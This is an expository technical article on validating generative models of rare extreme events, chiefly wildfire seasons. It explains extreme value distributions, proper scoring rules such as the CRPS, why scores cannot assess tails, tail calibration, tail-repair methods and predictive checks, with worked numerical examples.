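# Validating generative models of rare extreme events without ground truth

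## What is being validated, and what it means to have no ground truth

A generative model of extreme events is a computer model that produces many synthetic events, such as storms, heatwaves or wildfires, meant to follow the distribution of real ones. Insurers, dam engineers and fire agencies can use such models because the historical record is too short to answer their questions. Forty years of fire maps cannot provide a representative sample of fires that occur once in five centuries, but a model can generate ten thousand synthetic years. Validation tests whether those synthetic years can be trusted, which is difficult because the most important events in them have few or no real counterparts.

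### Synthetic seasons and forecasts

A generative model of wildfire seasons in northern California starts from the climate of each month and randomly draws how many fires occur, where they burn and how large each one grows. Each run produces one simulated season, a list of perhaps thirty fires with dates, places and burned areas. Another run under the same conditions produces a different list. If 100 of 10,000 simulated seasons burn more than a million acres, the model's probability for such a season is 1%, with a sampling error of about 0.1 percentage points. More runs would reduce the sampling error but would not correct errors in the model itself.

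A forecast of where a particular fire's edge will be in twelve hours, given the current wind, can be checked against the next day's map. A synthetic fire season has no such map, so many synthetic seasons have to be compared, as a group, with the few real ones. *FireGen* (Hineman, Kleiber and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between its generative model, built for offline risk assessment, and predictive models for real-time use.

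Some generative models are statistical. *The Western United States Large Forest-Fire Stochastic Simulator (WULFFSS) 1.0* (Williams, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) uses regressions to estimate the monthly probability of fire in each 12-kilometre cell of western forest and the size of each fire, then adds random variation. Other models are neural networks. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces samples while another is trained to distinguish them from real data. *Beyond the Norm* (Gu, Zhang and Wang, 2025), a survey of synthetic data for rare events, reports that such networks tend to produce typical samples and represent extremes poorly. One cause is that the network builds its samples from random noise, usually drawn from a light-tailed distribution such as the Gaussian, which limits how extreme the samples can be. The survey lists wildfire among the underexplored applications.

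A simulator computes events from stated physical or empirical rules. *A simulation of probabilistic wildfire risk components for the continental United States* (Finney, McHugh and colleagues, 2011) simulates how fires ignite and grow across maps of fuel and terrain, using 10,000 to 50,000 years of artificial weather for each of 134 planning areas. A simulator that runs on random weather like this is also a generative model.

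An emulator is a machine-learning model that imitates a simulator or a reanalysis with much less computation. A reanalysis is a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. The most used is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (Paciorek and Cooley, 2025) used ACE2, an emulator trained on ERA5, to generate 10,560 years of simulated weather. Each 880-year run took about 36 hours on one graphics processor.

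### Tails, return periods and extreme value distributions

The tail of a distribution holds its rarest and largest values. Engineers describe positions in the tail by return period, which is one divided by the yearly probability of exceeding a given level, called the return level. A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of happening each year. The US Geological Survey (USGS) explains in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* that this chance is the same every year, so two such floods can occur in consecutive years. The "100 years" is the average time between floods over a very long period under fixed conditions. If the climate or the fuel changes, the return period of a given fire changes too.

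Planners can need estimates of levels far beyond any on record. In 2024 the US National Academies proposed changing the definition of the rainfall that dams and nuclear plants must withstand, from the largest depth possible to a depth with an extremely low probability of being exceeded in any given year. Paciorek and Cooley therefore estimate rainfall depths for return periods of 10,000 years and more.

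Extreme value theory supplies the usual means of getting there. Let $M$ be the largest value in a block of observations, such as a year of daily rainfall. Under broad conditions, as the blocks grow longer, the distribution of $M$ approaches the generalised extreme value distribution:

$$P(M \le x) \approx \exp\left\{-\left[1+\xi\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

Here $\mu$ sets the location, $\sigma$ the scale, and $\xi$ is the shape parameter. The formula applies where the bracket is positive. The alternative is to keep every value above a high threshold $u$. As the threshold rises, the values beyond it approach the generalised Pareto distribution, with the same shape parameter and a scale $\sigma'$ that depends on the threshold:

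$$P(X \le x \mid X>u) \approx 1-\left[1+\xi\,\frac{x-u}{\sigma'}\right]^{-1/\xi}$$

The shape parameter $\xi$ determines the type of tail. If it is negative, the tail is bounded, so no event can exceed a certain size. If it is zero, the tail is unbounded but decays exponentially. If it is positive, the tail is heavy, so very large events are rare but still have a non-negligible probability, and only moments of order below $1/\xi$ are finite. The variance is therefore infinite when $\xi$ is 0.5 or more.

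An invented example shows how much hangs on this number. Suppose that on average one fire a year exceeds 10,000 acres, and that the scale is 20,000 acres. If $\lambda$ is the yearly number of exceedances, the $T$-year return level is approximately $u+\frac{\sigma'}{\xi}\left[(\lambda T)^{\xi}-1\right]$, which gives:

| Shape parameter | 40-year level (acres) | 1,000-year level (acres) |
|---|---|---|
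| −0.2 | 62,000 | 85,000 |
| 0 | 84,000 | 148,000 |
| 0.5 | 223,000 | 1,235,000 |

The ratio of the highest level to the lowest grows from less than four at 40 years to more than fourteen at 1,000 years. Small errors in fitting the shape to a short record therefore turn into large errors in the levels that planners ask for.

Both distributions are also limits, and real data may be some way from them. Paciorek and Cooley could check this by counting how often rainfall passed a given level in 10,560 synthetic years. Fits to annual maxima put the 1,000-year and 10,000-year levels much too high, but fits to the 499 largest days, or fewer, agreed with the count. The estimated shape parameter fell as the threshold rose. With the 499 largest days it was negative in 56% of grid cells, although earlier studies of rainfall had generally found positive values. Those studies may have included too many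 ordinary storms in their fits, or, as Paciorek and Cooley acknowledge, the emulator's tail may be lighter than that of real rain.

### Why fire sizes are heavy-tailed

The wildfire record clearly shows the imbalance between small and large events. Williams and colleagues note that fewer than 10% of wildfires account for about 90% of the area burned in the western United States. In *Accounting for Extremes in Modeling the Size and Likelihood of Large Fires*, Asadian, Zaerpour and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,331 large fire perimeters from 1984 to 2024 and found that the top 1% made up 28.1% of the total area. Their figure is lower partly because the federal data they used exclude small fires, which in the West means those under 1,000 acres.

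One well-known explanation is self-organised criticality, in which some systems drift by themselves towards a state where events of all sizes occur. In the forest-fire model of Drossel and Schwabl, trees grow at random on a grid and a spark burns the whole connected patch it lands in. Near a critical density, the patch sizes follow a power law, a standard heavy-tailed distribution. Asadian and colleagues object that the model gives a power law only when someone tunes its ignition and growth rates to a narrow range. Outside that range, it produces mostly small fires or one enormous burn. Weather, power lines and fire crews act on real fire regimes from outside, and the heaviness of the tail varies between regions and over time.

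Finney and colleagues offer a more mundane explanation, which seems better supported. Their simulator closely matched historical fire size distributions without including this kind of self-organisation. They infer that a fire's size depends on both a place with room and fuel for growth and a run of weather that allows it. Most fires lack at least one of these, but a fire that has both can grow for weeks.

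Fuel limits how large a fire can grow, so the tail of the size distribution must bend down somewhere, but it is hard to tell where from forty years of data. Asadian and colleagues compared three distributions: a form of the Pareto, the lognormal and the Weibull. The Weibull fit ordinary large fires worst but fit the tail best when they grouped the data into ten large administrative areas. Across 105 smaller ecological regions, the Pareto and the lognormal fit the tail about equally well. Models fitted to the bulk of the data misjudged the yearly probability of very large fires by up to three orders of magnitude. A good fit to ordinary fires is therefore weak evidence that a model is right about the largest ones.

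### Four claims a validator may want to support

A synthetic fire season can be "realistic" in four ways, each of which needs its own evidence: its individual events are plausible, they occur with the right frequency, their joint structure is right, and they respond correctly to changed conditions.

Plausibility concerns one event at a time, such as whether a fire with a given outline could have burned in a given place and month. An expert needs no statistics to reject a fire that crosses a large lake or spreads under deep snow. But a model whose fires are all plausible could still produce million-acre fires ten times too often.

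Frequency is a property of the whole collection, so inspecting individual fires will not reveal it. Insurance prices and design levels depend directly on it.

Joint structure is how the size, place, duration and timing of events go together. Where a fire burns can matter far more to losses than its size. The August Complex of 2020, the largest fire in *Top 20 Largest California Wildfires* (2024), from the state fire agency CAL FIRE, burned 1,032,648 acres and destroyed 935 structures. The Eaton fire of January 2025 burned only 14,021 acres, but they were next to Los Angeles, and it destroyed 9,413 structures, according to CAL FIRE's *Top 20 Most Destructive California Wildfires* (2026). A model that placed fires at random on the map would be useless for estimating losses, even if its distribution of sizes were perfect. Whether fires burn at the same time is just as important to anyone who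 has to supply crews and aircraft. Four of the eight largest fires on the 2024 list date from August 2020, and together they burned more than two million acres. A model that draws each fire independently, with no shared weather, will almost never produce such a month, even if its size distribution is right.

The remaining claim is that the model responds correctly to changed conditions. Users run these models for a warmer climate or a thinned forest, which the training data do not contain. Williams and colleagues report that the annual forest area burned in the western United States grew about tenfold between 1985 and 2024, while the number of forest fires did not increase. A model fitted to those decades may link the growth to dry air and extend it indefinitely. But burned ground has less fuel, and past fires tend to limit later ones for 5 to 20 years. Williams and colleagues cite simulations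 in which a strong version of this effect halved the projected growth in burned area. A model that omits the effect could reproduce the past very well and still give badly wrong projections for 2050.

### Three senses of "no ground truth"

In the plainest sense, having no ground truth means that nobody has observed an event of the size in question. At the end of 2017, the largest California fire on CAL FIRE's list was the Thomas fire, at 281,893 acres. Less than three years later, the August Complex burned more than three and a half times as much. An analyst in 2017 whose model produced a million-acre fire would have had nothing on the list to compare it with, and might well have taken it for a model error. Older records are little help, because CAL FIRE considers those from before 1932 less reliable. New extremes continue to occur. Siegler (2026), in *The West's wildfire season is already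 breaking records, and it's not over*, reported for NPR on 11 August that more acres had already burned in Oregon than at any time in modern history.

A long enough wait can solve that problem, but a probability is never observed, even after the event. A million-acre fire in 2020 proves that such fires are possible, but it doesn't show whether their yearly probability was 1% or 0.1%. Forty years without one would favour 0.1% over 1% by a factor of only about 1.4, and forty years with exactly one would favour 1% by a factor of about 7. Neither result is close to decisive, and both factors assume that the years are independent and that nobody chose the million-acre threshold after seeing the fire.

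Pooling observations gets round this for common events. Williams and colleagues note that fire in a given cell and month can only be observed as a yes or a no, so they compare average probabilities with average frequencies over many cells and months. Their data covered 4.3 million cell-months, and fires occurred in 0.17% of them. There is no such pool for the largest fires. The statistician David Spiegelhalter argues, in an essay excerpted in *Why probability probably doesn’t exist* (2025), that a numerical probability "is not an objective property of the world" but a construction from judgements and assumptions, and that in most circumstances there is no true value to estimate. Even if a true probability does exist, a validator cannot observe it, and can only compare a model's probabilities with outcomes or with another model's probabilities.

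The last sense is easy to overlook because the reference data look like observations but are partly the output of a model. Williams and colleagues took their wind and sunshine data from a reanalysis because no long-term, spatially continuous records of direct observations exist. Agreeing with a reanalysis means agreeing with a blend of measurements and model output, which can be poor at the extremes. ERA5, for instance, underestimates the winds of strong tropical cyclones.

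Sometimes the reference contains no observed events. *Probabilistic Wildfire Spread Prediction Using an Autoregressive Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (2025) describes a neural network that forecasts a fire's spread over 12 hours. Its "ground truth" is 12,604 fires generated by the fire-spread simulator FARSITE. The developers excluded every simulated fire that crossed the edge of the study area, and they acknowledge that the network cannot predict fires larger than that area. A high score against this reference shows that the network imitates FARSITE on fires that stayed within the study area.

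Even a catalogue of real fires involves choices about what counts as one fire, and these choices, though defensible, change the tail of the size distribution. Williams and colleagues split up 56 entries in their data that each combined several separate forest fires. Asadian and colleagues cut each perimeter at regional boundaries, so a fire spanning two regions counts as two smaller ones.

### Verification and validation

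Verification checks whether the code does what its designers intended. For example, it checks that the sampler draws from the documented distribution, and that a fire with a sampled area of 50,000 acres covers 50,000 acres on the map, which it won't if someone has confused acres with hectares. Ground truth exists for these checks because the programmer wrote down what the code should do. One can draw a million values from a generalised Pareto distribution with a shape of 0.5 and compare the share above each level with the formula. A model can pass every check of this sort and still not describe any real forest.

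Validating a model means assessing whether it is good enough for a stated use. Paciorek and Cooley call such a model "fit for purpose", meaning that its output is close enough to the real world for the estimates to be useful, and they concede that this is by definition difficult or impossible to assess for the most extreme events. In their own experiment, the emulator's heaviest rainfalls exceeded anything in ERA5, so it can at least produce events outside the range of its training data. They do not claim to have resolved whether it does so at the right rate.

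The stated use also determines which errors matter. A fire agency that wants to know how many crews it needs in a bad August can tolerate crude fire outlines if the model gets simultaneous fires right. For an insurer covering houses in a single canyon, a fire placed in the wrong valley is a serious error, but errors in the acreage burned elsewhere in the state hardly matter.

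## What a short record and a good score can establish

The most direct way to check a model's frequencies is to compare them with the historical record. This test is weak for the largest events, and we can calculate how weak with simple arithmetic.

### How little forty quiet years rule out

Suppose a model puts the yearly probability $p$ of a fire larger than a million acres in some region at 1%, and forty years of maps show none. If years are independent, the probability of $n$ years without such a fire is $(1-p)^n$. With $p=0.01$ and $n=40$ this is 0.67, so the quiet record fits the model well. Under a rival model with a yearly probability of 1 in 400, it is 0.90. The likelihood ratio is only 1.35, so the record barely distinguishes the two models, much as in the earlier comparison of 1% with 0.1%.

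The same formula gives the largest yearly probability $p$ that a test at the 5% level would not reject after forty quiet years. Solving $(1-p)^{40}=0.05$ gives about 7%, so with 95% confidence the record rules out only events that happen more often than about once in 14 years. Rejecting a yearly probability of 1% would take 299 quiet years, and rejecting 0.1% would take 2,995. Even a 299-year record might not show that a model exaggerates the risk. If the model's figure were 1 in 100 and the true figure 1 in 400, there would be a 53% chance of at least one event in that time, and the test would then fail to reject the model's figure.

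An observed event is more informative, at least against models that make such events too rare. Suppose the true yearly probability is 1% and a model puts it at 0.1%. Under the model, the probability of at least one event in forty years is 4%, so a single event is enough to reject the model at the 5% level. But only a third of forty-year records would contain an event, and the other two thirds would give no grounds to reject a model that understates the risk tenfold. A second event doesn't settle much either, because a model with a yearly probability of 1% gives two or more events in forty years a probability of 6%, so it would not be rejected at the 5% level.

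### Pooling regions

The usual remedy is to pool records from several regions. Eight regions with forty years of records each give 320 region-years, more than the 299 the test requires. If, in all those years, no region exceeded the 100-year level the model gives for it, a validator could reject the model.

Regions can only share a test if their events are on a common scale. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, rescaled weather records from land areas worldwide by dividing the margin of each new record by the local year-to-year variability of monthly extremes. This makes the units comparable, but it doesn't guarantee that the tails have the same shape, and Asadian and colleagues found that the heaviness of the fire-size tail differs between regions. Pooling data can hide differences between groups. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized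 Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, ranked five tail models on a set of car-injury claims, then divided the claims by policyholder characteristics. One division left the pooled ranking unchanged, but another changed it.

Shared weather is a bigger problem for fire. When every pair of $m$ regions has the same correlation $\rho$ between their extreme years, the average frequency over all of them is only as precise as an average over

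$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent regions. For rare events, $\rho$ is close to the probability that one region has an extreme year given that another has one. If that probability is 0.3, eight regions are worth 2.6, and the 320 region-years shrink to about 103. More regions would hardly help, because $m_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$, which here is 3.3 regions or 133 years. The cluster of huge fires in August 2020 is a reason to expect strong dependence between neighbouring regions.

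A changing climate also makes the older years of a record less useful. In a stable climate with independent years, the 44th year of a record has a 1-in-44 chance of beating the previous 43. Van Velthoven and colleagues cite work showing that heat records over land are now broken several times more often than they would be in a stable climate. A record without extreme events is weak evidence about such a trend. If the yearly probability of a huge fire rises steadily from 0.25% to 1.75% over forty years, the probability of seeing none is 0.67, the same as with a constant 1%, but the planner's present risk is 1.75 times as high.

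### Proper scoring rules and the CRPS

A scoring rule uses the observed value itself, whereas an exceedance count records only which side of a threshold the value fell on. The rule assigns a penalty $S(F,y)$ to a forecast distribution $F$ when the value $y$ occurs. For a generative model of fire seasons, $F$ could be the distribution of burned area over thousands of simulated seasons under one year's climate, and $y$ the area that burned that year.

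A scoring rule is proper if, whenever the observations $Y$ come from a distribution $G$, no forecast has a better expected score than $G$ itself:

$$\mathbb{E}_G\,S(G,Y)\le \mathbb{E}_G\,S(F,Y)\quad\text{for every } F.$$

It is strictly proper if only $G$ reaches the minimum. Under a proper rule, forecasters cannot improve their expected score by reporting anything other than what they believe. One example is the logarithmic score, $-\log f(y)$, where $f$ is the density of the forecast. Another, very common in weather forecasting, is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

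$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left[F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\right]^2dz$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if the observation is at or below $z$ and 0 otherwise. The bracket is the difference between the forecast probability of a value at or below $z$ and this indicator. The integral adds up the squared differences over all thresholds $z$. A lower CRPS is better. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error.

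The CRPS suits generative models because it requires only samples, whereas the logarithmic score requires a density, which many neural networks do not provide. The CRPS equals the average distance between the simulated values and the observation, minus half the average distance between pairs of simulated values.

All strictly proper scores have the same optimum, but they can rank imperfect forecasts differently. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) stress in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* that changing the score can change the order of competing models when data are finite. Every wildfire model is imperfect, so in practice it matters how heavily a proper score penalizes a wrong tail.

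### A wrong tail with an almost perfect score

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that the penalty for forecasting too heavy a tail can be arbitrarily small. Their result holds for any proper scoring rule, true distribution $G$, and distribution $H$ with a heavier tail than $G$, provided the expected scores are finite. For every $\varepsilon>0$, there is a forecast $F$ whose tail is as heavy as that of $H$ and whose expected score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

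The proof is short. Let $F=(1-\lambda)G+\lambda H$, a forecast that draws from $H$ with a small probability $\lambda$ and from $G$ otherwise. Far enough out, the heavier component always dominates, so $F$ has the tail of $H$ even if $\lambda$ is one in a billion. Write $\bar S(F,G)$ for the expected score of the forecast $F$ when $G$ is true. Propriety implies that

$$0\le \bar S(F,G)-\bar S(G,G)\le\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\left[\bar S(G,H)-\bar S(H,H)\right]$$

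and the right-hand side shrinks to zero with $\lambda$. The shape parameter of the mixture stays at the larger of the two values throughout.

A worked example gives a sense of the sizes involved. Let the true distribution $G$ be exponential with mean 1, which has a shape parameter of zero. Let the forecast $F$ consist of 99% $G$ and 1% of a generalised Pareto distribution $H$ with shape 0.5 and scale 1, so heavy that its variance is infinite. For the CRPS, the expected penalty for using $F$ instead of $G$ is

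$$\int_0^\infty (F-G)^2\,dz=0.01^2\int_0^\infty (H-G)^2\,dz\approx 0.0001\times 0.057,$$

or about 0.000006.

| | Truth $G$ | Forecast $F$ |
|---|---|---|
| Expected CRPS | 0.500000 | 0.500006 |
| Level exceeded with probability 1/100 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Level exceeded with probability 1/1,000 | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| Level exceeded with probability 1/10,000 | 9.2 | 18.0 |
| Probability of a value above 20 | 1 in 485 million | 1 in 12,100 |

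The forecast overstates the probability of a value above 20 by a factor of about 40,000, but this worsens its score by only roughly a thousandth of one percent. In a real comparison, sampling noise would hide so small a difference. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.0018 from one observation to the next, so the expected difference would reach the usual 5% significance threshold only after some 250,000 independent observations.

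The threshold-weighted CRPS scores only the part of the distribution that matters, by taking the same integral over values of $z$ above some high level $u$. It is still proper, provided the validator fixes $u$ without looking at the outcome. With $u=5$ in the example, the relative penalty for the wrong tail rises about twentyfold, but only to 0.02%. The theorem also covers weighted scores, since they are proper. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to classes of scoring rules, so using several scores at once does not solve the problem either.

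The theorem matters less to users who do not need the far tail. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that the shape parameter is often used to estimate something else, such as a high quantile, and that scoring functions for quantiles do exist. In the example, $F$ puts the 1-in-100 level only 2% too high, so an engineer designing to that level could use either distribution. But at the 1-in-10,000 level, $F$ gives a value twice as large as $G$ does, and checking that quantile directly would take tens of thousands of observations.

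Real forecasts show the same effect. Allen and colleagues compared methods for correcting one-day rainfall forecasts at 112 stations in central Europe, using 81,548 pairs of forecasts and observations from 2017 and 2018. One method used a logistic distribution, which has a light tail, and another used a generalised extreme value distribution. The logistic forecasts had the better CRPS, by about 1%, but their tails were clearly too light, so choosing between the two by CRPS would have favoured the method that understates heavy rain.

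### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring models only on the cases that turned out extreme is worse than scoring them on all cases, even if the extremes hardly affect the overall score. A forecaster judged only on disasters does well by always predicting disaster, a problem that Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) call the forecaster's dilemma in a paper of that name.

Their demonstration uses an observation $Y$ that is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance 2/3. The mean itself varies from case to case, in such a way that $Y$ has a standard normal distribution overall. One forecaster knows $\mu$ and predicts it, which is the best anyone can do. A second ignores it and always predicts zero. The third, the "extremist", knows $\mu$ but deliberately adds 2.5 to it every time. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases and computed the mean squared error, first over all of them and then over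 the largest 5%:

| Forecaster | All cases | Cases with $Y$ above 1.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist beats the perfect forecaster on the extreme cases because a large outcome usually comes partly from a high mean and partly from luck, which nobody can forecast. When $Y$ is 2, $\mu$ averages only 0.67, so the perfect forecast is on average 1.33 too low, while the extremist's is 1.17 too high. The same thing happens with probabilistic forecasts.

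Courts and newspapers often judge forecasts only by the disasters that happened. Lerch and colleagues cite the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after a trial over the failure to warn the public, and the country's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Someone testing fire models can make the same mistake by choosing the model whose simulations came closest to the ten worst seasons on record, which tends to favor a model that exaggerates every season.

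The dilemma has already affected how researchers interpret the evidence on machine-learned weather models. Zhang and colleagues found that such models underestimated record-breaking heat, cold and wind, especially when a record was broken by a wide margin, and concluded that the models cannot extrapolate. Van Velthoven and colleagues object that each of those models issued a single forecast, trained to be close to the average of the possible outcomes. Even a perfect forecast of that average would underestimate the extremes on days selected for being extreme, and the error would grow with how extreme the days were. The pattern alone therefore cannot show that the models fail to extrapolate.

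Their own test keeps every case. They compared four machine-learned ensembles, which produce many forecasts for each day, with the leading physics-based ensemble over land in 2022, using the threshold-weighted CRPS with the local historical record as the threshold. Suppose the record is 40 °C and a forecast puts much of its probability above that. If the day reaches only 38 °C, the score still penalizes the forecast for the false alarm, so exaggerating does not improve a model's score on average. Measured against the ERA5 reanalysis, the machine-learned ensembles did better than the physics-based one for heat and cold records at almost all lead times and margins.

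That is good evidence of relative skill. But Van Velthoven and colleagues found that some systems with better tail scores still gave records too much or too little probability overall, and that some of the improvement came mainly from days when no record fell. A generative model can likewise beat its rival on a proper tail score and still produce extremes at the wrong frequency.

### Tail calibration and its need for exceedances

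Allen and colleagues propose checking the frequencies directly. A forecast is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 10% happen about 10% of the time. Standard calibration checks mostly reflect ordinary cases, and Allen and colleagues prove that a forecast can pass one and still be unreliable in the tail. Their alternative, tail calibration, covers only outcomes beyond a high threshold $t$ and has two parts.

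The first concerns how often observations exceed the threshold. Given pairs of forecasts $F_i$ and observations $y_i$, the occurrence ratio divides the number of exceedances that happened by the number that the forecasts led one to expect:

$$\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{y_i>t\}}{\sum_i \left(1-F_i(t)\right)}$$

A ratio above one means that the forecasts make exceedances too rare. The second part concerns how large the exceedances are. For each observation above $t$, one computes

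$$z_i=\frac{F_i(y_i)-F_i(t)}{1-F_i(t)},$$

which is the forecast probability, given an exceedance, of a value no larger than the one observed. If the forecast tail is right, these numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they crowd towards 1, the forecast tail is too light. A forecast is tail calibrated when both conditions hold as $t$ rises towards the largest possible value.

Neither part is enough by itself. A forecast that triples every tail probability still gets the relative sizes of extreme events right, so it passes the severity check, but its occurrence ratio is one third. Forecasts with the right average exceedance rate can still predict severe events for the wrong days, and they then fail the severity check.

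Tail calibration can detect the error in the mixture forecast $F$ described above with far fewer observations than the CRPS, which needed some 250,000. The occurrence ratio of $F$ is 0.90 at a threshold of 5, which is easy to miss, but 0.14 at a threshold of 10. About 9,300 observations without a value above 10 would be enough to reject $F$ at the 5% level, and if $G$ is true, a sample of that size has no such value about two times in three. The comparison slightly favors tail calibration because the threshold of 10 was chosen with knowledge of where $F$ goes wrong, and 9,300 yearly values are still far more than any historical record contains.

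The rainfall study had enough data to show a difference between methods. Allen and colleagues used thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 millimetres a day. At 10 and 15 millimetres, every method except the extreme value distribution decisively failed both the severity and occurrence tests. That distribution did much better, but not perfectly. Its p-values at the three thresholds were 0.00, 0.01 and 0.83 on the severity test, and 0.59, 0.13 and 0.04 on the occurrence test.

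Two features of the study limit what it can establish about rare events. First, the tests treat all 81,548 pairs as independent, although one band of rain can cross dozens of stations in a day, so the p-values are probably too small. Second, the 15-millimetre threshold is roughly the 99.5th percentile of the rainfall measurements. Rainfall exceeds it about once in 200 days, which gives some 400 exceedances in the data set, but a 100-year storm is far rarer. For million-acre fires in California, CAL FIRE's list contains one exceedance, so the severity check would consist of a single number between 0 and 1.

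Bladt and Øhlenschlæger offer another reply to Brehmer and Strokorb's theorem. They divide each of the $k$ largest observations by a threshold, the $(k+1)$th largest, and score the models only on these ratios. As the sample grows, so does the threshold, and for a heavy-tailed distribution the ratios approach a Pareto distribution that depends only on the shape parameter. A strictly proper score can then identify the correct shape. The theorem does not apply because the method scores the limiting tail instead of the whole distribution. But the method assumes that the tail is heavy, so it cannot help decide whether fire sizes have a heavy tail or a bounded one. It also requires a $k$ small enough to stay in the tail but large enough to give a stable answer.

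Building tail scores into training doesn't help much either. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) warns that a model trained on a weighted score may still lack tail calibration. It proposes adding a separate penalty for tail miscalibration, but measuring that miscalibration also requires exceedances.

### Tails supplied by assumption

When the data cannot determine the tail of a distribution, a modeller can take it from theory. Several recent methods use a neural network to learn what the data can determine, and take the tail from extreme value theory or from a distribution chosen in advance. These methods can generate events far more extreme than any in the record, with mathematical guarantees that depend on the methods' assumptions.

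*An Extreme Value Perspective on Learning Stress Laws* (Gupta and Deo, 2026) splits each extreme event into a size and a direction. For a storm measured at many stations, the size is its overall magnitude and the direction is the pattern of rain across the stations. A standard generative network learns the directions from events above a moderately high threshold, and a formula supplies the sizes. With 10,000 observations, for example, the network might train on the largest 100, and the method would then extrapolate to events with a probability of one in a million.

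For heavy tails, the formula is a Pareto distribution. Gupta and Deo prove that the relative error of the resulting density goes to zero as the threshold rises if the data are "regularly varying", meaning that far enough out, the density settles into a fixed power-law form in which sizes are Pareto and independent of direction. For lighter tails, such as the Gaussian, they assume a different limiting form and prove only that the error in the logarithm of the density, relative to that logarithm, goes to zero. This is a weaker result, because a 5% error in the logarithm can turn a probability of one in a million into one in 500,000. Both results assume that the distribution of directions above the threshold is known exactly, and the reported experiments cover only simulated heavy-tailed data.

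Gupta and Deo acknowledge that the method may fail, for instance when different mechanisms take over at different levels of severity. This can happen with the mixture $F$, whose heavy component outweighs the exponential one only above a level of about 8, which fewer than one value in a thousand exceeds. A method fitted to sizes just above 5 would capture mostly the exponential part and extrapolate the wrong tail, even though $F$ satisfies the assumption in the limit. Wildfire could well behave like this if the very largest fires require a combination of wind, drought and failed suppression that ordinary large fires do not.

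*Radial Tail Repair* (Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello, 2026) describes a related method that repairs a diffusion or flow model after training. Both kinds of model are networks that turn random noise into samples step by step. The method fits one Pareto tail to the sizes of the real events above a threshold $u$ and another to those of the generated events. It estimates the shape parameter by averaging $\log(R_i/u)$ over the sizes $R_i$ above the threshold. Where the generated tail is too light, the method stretches the generated events outward, without changing their directions, until the two tails match. It requires at least 300 events above the threshold.

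If the tail is Pareto, three hundred exceedances are enough for a usable estimate of its shape. With a true shape of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.03, which leads to an error of roughly 20% in the estimated size of an event a thousand times rarer than the threshold. The error grows with further extrapolation. The proof that the correction converges to the right one also requires tails that approach a Pareto form at a known kind of rate. The correction does not reduce any error in the directions.

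Cherkaoui and colleagues tried the method on the final sizes of US wildfires from 1992 to 2024. It gave the far tail too much weight, which they attribute to fitting an exact Pareto distribution to a tail that is only approximately Pareto. Consistent with this, Asadian and colleagues found that the Weibull, which has a lighter tail than any Pareto, fit the largest fires best in large administrative areas. The overcorrection was visible because the data set was large enough that some real fires could be held back for comparison. It could easily have gone unnoticed with a few hundred fires from a single region.

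Chang and Sapsis (2025), in *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning*, go further and require no extreme events in the training data. If extremes have probability $\delta$, a data set of at most $\log p/\log(1-\delta)$ observations contains none with probability at least $p$. With $\delta=0.01$ and forty observations, $p$ is 0.67, as before. They prove that a model that is accurate where such data are plentiful, and inaccurate where they are missing, must get the distribution of outcomes wrong by at least a certain amount. Fitting ordinary events better cannot remove this error, so the missing information has to come from outside the data.

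Some training methods use a reference distribution for one summary of each event, such as the highest rainfall anywhere on the map. They minimise the usual prediction error plus a penalty for the distance between the model's distribution of that summary and the reference. In one experiment, a network learned to turn coarse rainfall maps of the United States into detailed ones. It trained on half a year of paired maps and the upper tail of the daily maximum from 25 years of detailed data. Its output over the 25 years closely matched that tail, which a network trained without the penalty missed completely.

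The reference distribution constrains how often high maxima occur, but not where. Some of the generated extremes were in the wrong place, and one appeared on a day that had none. In a simpler test with a single hidden peak, Chang and Sapsis trained the network twenty times from different starting points. The location of the peak varied between runs with a standard deviation of 4.0, although the true peak was only 2.9 from the centre of the map.

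The strongest guarantees also assume that the reference distribution is the true one, which a short record cannot establish. Chang and Sapsis tested what happens when it is not by deliberately imposing a heavier tail than that of the real data. The network produced heavier rain in response, and they state that the experiment does not validate either the assumed tail or the resulting amounts of rain. A close match between a model's tail and the one imposed in training therefore verifies that the model learned the imposed tail, but is not evidence that real storms follow the same distribution.

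## Comparing simulated wildfires with recorded ones

A model's simulated fires should at least resemble the recorded ones, whether its tail comes from data or from an assumption. The usual test is a predictive check, in which a validator simulates many records from the fitted model and asks whether the real record looks like one of them.

### Predictive checks and the double use of data

The validator first chooses a summary $T$ of a record, such as the total area burned or the largest number of fires in any month. The fitted model then produces $S$ artificial records $y^{(1)},\dots,y^{(S)}$, each as long as the real record $y$. The p-value of the check is the share of artificial records whose summary is at least as large as the real one:

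$$p=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathbf{1}\{T(y^{(s)})\ge T(y)\}$$

A value close to 0 or 1 means that the real record would be unusual if the model were right.

One failed check can be enough to reject a model. The Klamath Mountains of northwestern California had 216 large fires between 1984 and 2023, 32 of them in a single month. In the simplest model, fires start independently at a steady rate, so the number per month follows a Poisson distribution. Even if all 216 fires had started in August, an average of 5.4 each August, the chance of 32 or more in any of the forty Augusts would be less than one in a trillion, so the steady-rate model is clearly wrong.

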